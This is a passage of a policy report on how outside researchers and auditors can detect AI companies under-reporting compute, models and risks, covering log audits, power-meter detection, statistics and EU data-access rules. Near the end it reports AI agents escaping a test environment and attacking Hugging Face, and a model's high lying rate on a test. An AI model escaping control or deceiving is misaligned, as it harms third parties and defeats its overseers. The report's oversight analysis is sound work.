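Most of that evidence is still internal. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a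 finding depended on it, and the published version includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can tell roughly where the gaps are, which they can't do with an ordinary company report.

People without inside access still have to trust METR's judgment on some central points. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number. METR's researchers also acknowledge limits to what they saw. They found no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detailed information.

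Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding details of research methods. It is less clear that the same argument justifies withholding broad totals, such as the number of chips that run internal agents, though competitors could learn something about the company's priorities even from those.

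Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams and would monitor measures such as those it published in September. If that happens, they could check the count of 30,000 agents against the logs.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

METR set out to measure research progress, but an auditor checking whether a company had left out some internal use would need to account for all its compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among purposes such as AI R&D, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow the development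 of more capable AI. The group argues that most limits on AI research would be unenforceable without such reports, because a company could do the restricted work on unmonitored chips.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the accounting could work. The company would record every workload in a database, including its chip-hours and details such as the chip type, the user, the model and whether the work was R&D, internal inference or external inference. One sample entry is an R&D job that used 96,000 chip-hours. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, classify the research and publish the totals.

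The auditor's basic check is whether the log's entries add up to the number of hours the chips were available. A company with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its log covers 67 million, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other 5 million. The chips may have been idle, since 7% is the idle share in Larsen and Dean's example. But 5 million chip-hours is almost twice what DeepSeek reported for V3's pretraining, so even a small unexplained share can matter. The auditor also needs a separate count of the company's chips, including rented ones. Otherwise the log could account for every chip-hour at the sites it covers but leave out another site.

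It can also be hard to classify work as internal or customer use. An employee may use a public model through the same interface as customers, and a company may train a new model on conversations it first generated for customers. The company and auditor need a rule for such cases, or they could reach different totals from the same logs.

To check that an entry describes the work accurately, an auditor could repeat some of it. With the original model, data and code, the auditor would run a short part of a logged training job again and compare the results. This is called recomputation, and it has several problems:

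- It requires the company's most valuable secrets, so the auditor would probably have to work inside the company's own facilities or in a very secure one.
- Repeated runs rarely match exactly, because large groups of chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The auditor has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.
- It is expensive. Repeating just 1% of a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take nearly as much compute as the whole of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.
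- It can confirm that the listed work happened, but it can't show that the company did no other work. It also doesn't reveal whether a request came from an employee or a customer.

Recomputation is therefore most useful alongside a full count of chips and hours. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be reliable enough if companies had strong reasons to evade it, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. This is their own estimate for a system that companies have yet to adopt. An error that small would be a great improvement on subtraction, but if the 6% refers to total compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could still have 60,000 of them unaccounted for. At 40% utilization, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, in about seven weeks.

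### Measuring power at the site

A power meter provides evidence that doesn't depend on the company's logs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a meter at a data center could reveal a training run when the operator had declared only inference. During most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results before the next step, so their power use rises and falls together about once a second. Chips running inference handle user requests that start and finish at different times, so their power use varies without a steady rhythm.

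The frequency of training steps also drifts, because each step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. A test for one fixed frequency can therefore lose the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that tracks the frequency as it changes.

The tests of the method used simulated data. In the model of a whole data center, one job accounts for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs run in the background. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second (2 Hz) and average each over no more than half a second. Ordinary billing meters usually add up the energy used over many minutes, which would erase the rhythm.

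With continuous monitoring, a 1% false-alarm rate could mean about three false alarms a day for an honest operator, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues also analyzed a full day of data at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, but most concealed runs in their simulations were still detectable over a day.

The method detects a regular cycle, so other computing with a similar cycle can also trigger it. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center with many chips, and real equipment may smooth the power signal or add other patterns. They cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp on real hardware, in which a probe on a graphics chip's power cables distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. But that probe could take 10 million readings a second and needed access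 to an individual server, while a meter at the edge of a site measures the combined load of everything inside.

Even with a perfect version of this test, a meter couldn't show whether inference was for customers or staff, because a company's own agents run inference when they write code, just as a customer's chatbot does. The meter could show that a site supposedly serving customers was mostly training a model, although reinforcement learning may be hard to classify because its chips spend much of their time generating answers. An outside researcher also can't install a suitable meter without the cooperation of the operator, the power company or a government.

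The evidence on internal use makes a stronger case for inspectors and auditors than the evidence on public models does. METR's work shows that outside experts can learn a lot when a company lets them in, but Anthropic invited METR, withheld some data and controlled what METR could publish. An auditor with a legal right to the logs would be in a stronger position. The "trust but verify" approach can also help, because an employee or auditor can check a specific published figure, such as 30,000 agents, against the records.

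## When does a discrepancy show under-reporting?

An auditor with access to a company's records can check a published figure against them. Outside researchers can usually compare the figure only with their own estimate, and the two will rarely agree exactly. A gap may mean the company under-reported, but it can also have an innocent cause.

### Innocent explanations for a gap

Different definitions can produce large gaps between correct figures. A company might report the power its AI chips use, while a researcher estimates the power of the whole site. Eight H100s draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, but the server that contains them draws 10.2, according to the specifications Epoch AI uses. Cooling and other overhead at an efficient site add about 8%, for a total of 11 kilowatts. The researcher's figure would be almost twice the company's.

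A narrow definition can also obscure a model's legal status. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 30% of that amount for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.04 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. If the developer published only the pretraining figure, the figure would be accurate but the model would look exempt.

Dates matter because AI companies are expanding quickly. A company that doubles its capacity every year has about 41% more than it had six months earlier, so an accurate figure from the spring can look like a serious omission by the fall.

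Leased chips can also be counted twice or left out entirely. When SpaceXAI agreed to rent its first Memphis data center to Anthropic, SpaceXAI could still count the 300,000 H100-equivalents there as chips it owned, and Anthropic could count them as chips it used. If each company instead counted only chips it both owned and used, neither total would include them.

The estimate may also be wrong. The paper on MedBERT, a medical AI model, reports a week of training on a single V100 chip but doesn't specify the number format or whether the training used the chip's specialized matrix hardware. Epoch AI notes that these two details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

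Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by reading the company's definitions and asking the company about the gap. Estimation error is harder to rule out, but they can calculate how likely it is to have caused the gap.

### How large the gap must be

Suppose a developer reports 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP for all of a model's training, and an outside estimate is 2 × 10^26. The estimate has a 90% range of a factor of three either way, the range Epoch AI gives for its most certain entries. The true figure could therefore easily be anywhere from 0.67 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26, which includes the developer's figure.

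Errors in such an estimate multiply, because the estimate is itself a product of several uncertain numbers. Statisticians therefore usually assume that the error is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of the estimate. On a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. A factor of three therefore corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations, and one standard deviation is ln 3 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.67. The estimate is twice the American threshold of 10^26, so:

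chance that the truth exceeds 10^26 = Φ(ln 2 ÷ 0.67) ≈ Φ(1.04) ≈ 85%

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. To reach 95%, the estimate would have to be about 3 × 10^26. The chance that the developer under-reported at all, by any amount above 0.8 × 10^26, is about 91%.

These percentages assume a flat prior. Before seeing the estimate, the researcher treats every doubling of compute as equally likely and gives the developer's figure no weight. That is unfair to the developer if most companies report honestly. If one report in ten is false, the odds of under-reporting start at 1 to 9. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 is at most 2.6 times as likely if the developer under-reported as if the report is correct. This raises the odds to at most 2.6 to 9, a 22% chance.

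| Outside estimate (FLOP) | Chance that the truth exceeds 10^26, with a flat prior | Highest chance of under-reporting, if one report in ten is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^26 | 50% | 11% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 85% | 22% |
| 3 × 10^26 | 95% | 44% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 99% | 83% |

With a flat prior, an estimate of 3 × 10^26 strongly suggests under-reporting, but if one report in ten is false, the developer is still more likely than not to be honest. Nobody knows the real share of false reports, so researchers should show how their conclusion changes with the share they assume.

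More precise estimates would make it much clearer whether the true figure exceeds the threshold. If the 90% range were a factor of 1.5, an estimate of 2 × 10^26 would put the chance that it does above 99%, again with a flat prior. A second estimate of 2 × 10^26 with the same factor-of-three range would raise the chance from 85% to about 93%, but only if its errors were independent of the first estimate's. Two researchers who both guess the number of chips from the same news story don't have independent estimates. Costa found a similar problem in an audit of the wider public record on AI progress. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from a single METR measurement program, so the record contained much less independent evidence than 71 separate measurements would provide.

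### How many accusations would be false

Researchers who check many companies will flag some honest ones by chance. If five of 50 disclosures under-report, and a test detects 80% of under-reporting but also flags 5% of honest disclosures, it will flag on average four disclosures that under-report and about two that are honest. Roughly a third of the flags would be false. If only one of the 50 disclosures under-reported, about three-quarters of the flags would be false.

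An 80% detection rate is also optimistic for estimates of training compute. If the 90% range extends a factor of three in either direction, a researcher who wants a 5% false alarm rate can flag a report only when the estimate is more than three times the reported figure. The test would then detect 80% of under-reporters only if they disclosed less than about a fifth of their compute. It would detect a developer that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and reported 0.8 × 10^26 only 39% of the time. If all five under-reporters had disclosed that share of their compute, the researcher would flag about two of them, along with the same two honest companies.

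Requiring two independent tests to agree reduces false alarms. With the original rates of 80% and 5%, both tests would flag about three of the five under-reporters and, on average, 0.1 honest companies. However, this would miss about two under-reporters instead of one. A single flag is a good reason to question the company or look for a different kind of evidence, such as a permit or a contract, but it isn't enough to accuse the company publicly.

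### Why the missing figures are not random

Researchers can make these comparisons only for models that have figures, and those models aren't typical. In Costa's August 2026 audit of 62 models, 19 had no compute estimate, and all 19 were among the 27 closed models. If the missing estimates had been distributed at random, the chance that all 19 would fall on closed models would have been about one in 2 billion.

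Costa warns against treating the figures as missing at random, because disclosure depends on whether a model is open or closed, on the developer's practices and on the date. For example, if two of the 43 models with estimates exceeded 10^26 FLOP and both were closed, applying the overall rate of two in 43 to the 19 unknown models would give about one more, while applying the rate among closed models, two in eight, would give about five. Even five would be too low if developers disclose least about their largest models, as the transparency index by Wan and colleagues suggests. Without any assumptions about the missing models, a researcher could say only that between two and 21 of the 62 exceeded the threshold.

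The gaps also make it harder to judge a closed model's compute from its abilities. Only seven of the 62 models had both a compute estimate and a result on METR's test, which measures how long a task a model can complete. None of the open-weight models had a METR result, so all seven were closed.

### Estimating what nobody has listed

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch and mark some fish, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish. This method is called capture–recapture, and researchers can apply it to data centers by treating two lists as the two catches:

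estimated total = sites on list A × sites on list B ÷ sites on both

For example, researchers might find 40 data centers in satellite images and 30 in air-quality permits, with 20 on both lists. The satellite images show two-thirds of the sites in the permits, so they probably show about two-thirds of all sites. The estimated total is therefore 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60. The two lists together contain 50 different sites, which leaves about 10 on neither list. With samples this small, chance alone could make the estimated total wrong by about 10 in either direction.

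The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a site more likely to appear on the other. Large data centers violate this assumption because they are easy to see from space and also need permits for many generators. Suppose there are really 100 sites:

| | Actual sites | In satellite images | In permits | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 32 | 24 | about 19 |
| Small | 60 | 8 | 6 | about 1 |
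| All | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The researchers would get the same lists as before and still estimate a total of 60, although the true number is 100. Applying the formula to large and small sites separately would fix the bias in principle. But the estimate for small sites would then depend on a single site that appears on both lists, and finding one more by chance would cut the estimate in half.

Copying between lists causes the same kind of error. Epoch AI finds data centers partly by reading other databases, so sites in those databases are more likely to appear in its own. This makes the overlap too large, which makes the estimated total too small. The opposite happens when two groups deliberately search different regions, because their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too large.

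Capture–recapture can't account for sites that have no chance of appearing on either list. If an operator puts chips in an ordinary-looking warehouse and needs no unusual permit, that site adds nothing to the overlap between the lists or to the estimate. The method is therefore better suited to estimating how many sites researchers have overlooked than how many a company has hidden. It also estimates the number of buildings rather than the number of chips.

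Researchers need more specific evidence to show that a particular company under-reported. If a company publishes what it says is a complete list of its data centers, one confirmed site missing from the list is enough, without any statistical analysis, provided that the company's definitions cover that site.

### Comparing documents with promises

Researchers can also check a company's publications against its own written policies or legal disclosure requirements. They list the required items, look for each one and record what is missing. This needs no estimate of chips or FLOP, and anyone can repeat it. Disputes are still common, mostly over what the requirements mean.

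The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, does this for the safety frameworks of large AI companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the group's cases. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. The numerical limit made the mismatch obvious, but xAI could still dispute which models the limit covered.

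Gallagher infers that the public may have been using an unannounced Google model for seven days in February 2026. On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about safety evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had carried out further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

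This is plausible but unproven. The scores are weak evidence, since a mode that uses more computation on each question can score higher without a new underlying model. The release of Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later strengthens the inference, but only Google's records could confirm which weights were running on February 12.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a broader allegation, made by the Midas Project in September 2026, that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published a framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework describes risk tiers from one to three and covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. But the company's documents for the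 GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September assigned no tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyberattack abilities "critical", the highest level. The company said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

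The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* weakens one part of the allegation. OpenAI commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It provides no table of tiers for harmful manipulation and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but it doesn't plainly promise to publish a tier for every model.

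The allegation about loss of control is harder to dismiss. OpenAI lists loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability it currently estimates, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. OpenAI did report a new set of alignment tests for Astra, which examine whether a model behaves as intended. A regulator or court would have to decide whether those tests count as the promised assessment.

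A dispute in February 2026 depended on similarly vague wording. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released.

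California has since acted against OpenAI, but over a different matter. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attorney general subpoenaed the company at the end of September, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law more generally (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on November 16, alleging public nuisance and a violation of the Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. These actions do not establish whether OpenAI broke SB 53 by leaving out the tiers.

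The lawsuit illustrates how much outsiders can miss. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of every incident it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports.

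OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Another innocent but worrying explanation for a gap in a report, then, is that the company doesn't know the incident happened.

### Missing training-data summaries in Europe

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data using the European Commission's standard template, which leaves less room for argument. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a framework for grading these summaries and applies it to five. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project, and the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed.

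More importantly, Blankvoort and colleagues could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, but these fell far short of the template. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that large companies could write adequate summaries, since small teams had managed to. They suspect that companies were taking advantage of the Commission being unable to enforce the rule until August.

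Some summaries may be missing for an innocent reason, since the AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the European market before August 2, 2025. That grace period doesn't cover newer models such as Gemini 3, so it can't explain all the missing summaries.

OpenAI has been more forthcoming in California. Sokhansanj notes in a commentary on AB 2013 that OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted the training-data summaries that law requires, while xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to disclose trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. Researchers can compare what a company publishes under the two laws, but a difference may simply reflect what each law requires.

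In August 2026, the Commission sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks. The number of requests may understate the number of missing summaries, because companies that did take part in the talks may also have lacked one at that point. A request does not mean the Commission found that a company broke the law.

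### What this means for compute and deployment

The allegation about OpenAI's tiers concerns disclosures about risk, and the missing European summaries concern training data. Neither is evidence that a company under-reported its compute or concealed a model in public use.

Researchers could make a similar check on deployment by comparing the models on a company's price list with its published transparency reports. A new model without a report would be worth asking the company about, but it wouldn't prove a violation, because the model might be below the 10^26 threshold or only a minor update of one that already has a report.

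The same check is of little use for compute, because American laws don't require companies to publish a figure and the figure required by European law goes only to regulators. If lawmakers added a line for training compute to the public report, anyone could see when a company left it blank. Checking a number the company provided would still require an outside estimate or access to the company's records.

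Companies can also avoid being caught breaking promises by making fewer of them. Gallagher describes how Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many expected elements were missing or too vague to check.

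## What data outside researchers would need

Researchers struggle to tell an omission from an innocent gap partly because companies publish few figures about compute, and those they do publish use different definitions and dates. Six disclosures would make many omissions testable without revealing a model's design or training data:

| Disclosure | What outsiders could infer from it |
|---|---|
| Compute for each model's final training run, in FLOP and chip-hours | Whether the model exceeds a legal threshold |
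| Compute for all research, under the same definition | How much work the final-run figure leaves out |
| Total capacity on stated dates | Whether the company's total fits satellite images, chip sales and spending |
| Shares of chip-hours for training and research, serving customers, and internal use | Whether the research figures fit the total, and whether internal use is growing |
| A fixed identifier for each snapshot, used in both the API and safety reports | Whether the model on sale is the one the company says it tested |
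| A dated log of deployment changes | Whether the company announced a change that outsiders detected |

Companies have already published several of these kinds of data in some form. IBM and Writer disclosed compute for both final training runs and research, OpenAI reported its computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Together AI noted in its changelog that it had redirected requests to a different model.

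The two compute figures are useful together only if they count the same things. The final-run figure should include reinforcement learning, with separate lines for synthetic data and any base model the developer reused. Cursor, for example, would have listed Moonshot's work on Kimi K2.5 separately from its own training of Composer 2. The research figure should add experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. For total capacity, companies should count the chips they use, whether they own or rent them. The Memphis data center that SpaceXAI rents to Anthropic would then appear only in Anthropic's total.

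Chip-hours are worth publishing alongside FLOP because readers can add them up without guessing the chips' utilization. Suppose a company reports an average of 1 million H100-equivalents over a 90-day quarter, or 2.16 billion chip-hours, and that 30% of them, or 648 million, went to training and research. If its separate figures for final runs and other research add up to only 500 million, 148 million are missing. At 40% utilization, those would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold.

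A company that wanted to hide the 148 million chip-hours would have to change its other figures to match. It could understate its capacity by about 7%, which outside estimates are too imprecise to detect, or label the research as customer service, which outsiders can't see at all. The disclosures would therefore expose careless or very large omissions, but a modest, well-planned one could still go undetected. Even then, an employee or auditor would have a specific false number to report.

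The deployment log would allow a different kind of check, comparing two documents from the same company. The EU already requires social media platforms to file a record of each moderation decision and to publish periodic totals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the two. One platform had far fewer records of decisions prompted by ordinary users' notices than its published totals implied, and none for notices from "trusted flaggers", organizations whose complaints get priority. Researchers could similarly use a log of model changes to look for new models that have no transparency report.

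### Who gets to see the records

Even if a company published its chip-hour totals, outside researchers couldn't recalculate them without the chip logs, which only the company holds. Disclosures about how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning have a similar limit. Davies and Bearman (2026) proposed five measures of this in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Each had been reported by at least one leading developer, so they consider the full set feasible. But they point out that a third party can't reproduce a developer's scores without the reasoning text.

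Companies could publish their data, share it with approved researchers or open it to auditors. These options differ in how much of the work somebody else could repeat:

| Access | Who sees the data | What a third party could reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Everyone | All calculations from the published figures, but not the figures themselves unless the logs are public too |
| Vetted researchers | An approved team, for one project | The team's analysis, if regulators approve a second team for the same data |
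| Confidential audit | The auditor | Only the reasoning in the published report, unless a second auditor gets access |

Public release is the best option for company totals and deployment logs, since any reader can then challenge a mistake. Full chip logs are less suited to public release because they could reveal research projects and details about customers.

### Public records and confidentiality agreements

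Some useful figures are in government files. Reporters and residents can use state public-records laws to request permits, utility contracts and water records. Anyone else can request the same documents, so the research is easy to repeat.

Data-center companies often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements while they negotiate over a site, and may apply through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. As a result, residents may not learn who will use the building, or how much electricity and water it will need, until the project is well advanced.

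In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued *The Oregonian* to avoid releasing records of how much water Google's data centers used, arguing that the figures were a trade secret. The city settled the next year and released them. Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Electricity records would reveal more about compute, but a company could argue that those are trade secrets too.

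States could limit such agreements to the negotiations, then publish the name of each large site's main user and its annual electricity use. Researchers could use the electricity figure to estimate a site's IT power more precisely, as in the Omaha example. The name would help them determine who uses the site's computers, which satellite images can't show, although a cloud company may have thousands of customers in one building.

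### Vetted access in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, offers the most developed model for giving researchers access to company data. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask a company for publicly accessible data, and the company decides whether they qualify. Under Article 40(4), they ask regulators for access to non-public data.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how researchers can request non-public data. They apply through an online portal, and the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base normally has 80 working days to decide. The regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding, need the data, can keep it secure and will publish their results free of charge.

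If the researchers qualify, the regulator sends the company a formal request with a deadline and the conditions of access. The researchers may receive a copy of the data or have to analyze it in a secure computing environment that records what they do. The company can object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would create a significant vulnerability. It can also ask for mediation, at its own expense. Commercial concerns don't automatically justify a refusal, but they may lead to stricter conditions. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a company based in Ireland may be able to appeal the request under Irish law.

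Two features would be particularly useful for finding omissions. Companies must publish a catalog of the data they hold, but researchers can request data that isn't in it. Regulators publish a summary of every request they send, so the public can see what kind of data a team asked for and how the team will get access.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a team's failed application for data to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and learned on February 19 that it had failed five of seven criteria. The Irish regulator didn't accept the researchers' proof that they worked at universities, because the documents weren't in one of its official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that researchers should treat an application as a legal proceeding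 and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted researcher access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A day later, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, nobody had yet obtained access. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch had applied in the first week for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search rather than reading only Google's AI-written overview. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this investigation, but they may have meant only that it had applied.

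Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that even successful applicants can't share the data outside their team. Another group would have to go through the whole procedure to check the result.

### Enforcement against X

The Commission has acted more forcefully on public data. In December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access. X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to public data for research on Hungary's elections. The court confirmed that researchers have a right to such data and can sue in their own country.

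X has since promised free access, faster decisions and an outside audit. The European Commission has given the company six months from July to carry this out (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit.

A company can also grant access to incomplete data. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recorded what Instagram and TikTok showed two test accounts during two election periods, then looked for the same posts through the companies' research APIs. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) later reported in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. TikTok's research API supplied 32 of the 186 data fields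 that its website sent to users. Most of the missing fields on the two platforms would show how the companies moderate and rank posts.

Bekavac and Mayer could measure these omissions only because they had collected their own record of what users saw. A researcher with access to an AI company's chip logs would need a similar baseline, such as an independent count of its chips. Otherwise, the researcher couldn't tell whether the logs left out an entire data center.

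### Applying the European model to AI

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and the DSA's strictest rules will apply to it by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The classification is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the chatbot may count as a related system, but this is unsettled.

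Vetted researchers can request data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, or to assess what a company does about them. A request for the dates when OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT's search might qualify, since the regulation's examples of relevant data include tests of new features and change logs for moderation systems. Connecting these risks to the compute used for a training run or the number of chips running OpenAI's internal agents would be much harder. Giving vetted researchers access to those records would probably require a new law, though lawmakers could copy much of the existing procedure.

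### Who hires the auditor

Auditors can examine chip logs that a company would be reluctant to give a university. METR's study of Anthropic worked roughly this way. Charnock and colleagues also mention a METR report, the first to assess the risks of internal use across several companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models.

Two plans would make audits more common. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

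Both plans have the company hire its own auditor, which usually means it chooses and pays the firm. The DSA's annual audits have the same weakness. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, X received the only critical report of the first round and then switched auditors. They also found that auditors mostly checked only procedures. An AI company could pass such an audit with a good written method for counting compute, even if its count were wrong.

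A regulator could reduce the pressure on auditors by appointing them itself and billing the companies. If companies continue to choose their own auditors, they should at least have to disclose when they replace one and whether they had disagreed with it. American public companies already have to do this for their financial auditors.

The scope of the audit matters just as much, because Illinois doesn't require companies to publish a compute total, so an auditor who checks only legal compliance may have no total to test. To help find omissions, a published audit report should give the definitions, the figures the auditor tested and the number of chip-hours left unexplained, and describe any evidence the company withheld. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the count, but a second auditor could. For their own subject, Davies and Bearman similarly recommend that their audit be repeated, with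 deeper access, by evaluators placed inside several companies or by an independent verification organization.

### Trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit

xAI has taken the case against mandatory disclosure to court. In December 2025, it sued to block AB 2013, California's training-data law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company brought claims under the First, Fifth and 14th Amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

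In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that the judge found xAI could sue because California hadn't ruled out enforcing the law against it. But the judge found xAI's claim that the state was taking its property too abstract, since the company needed to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

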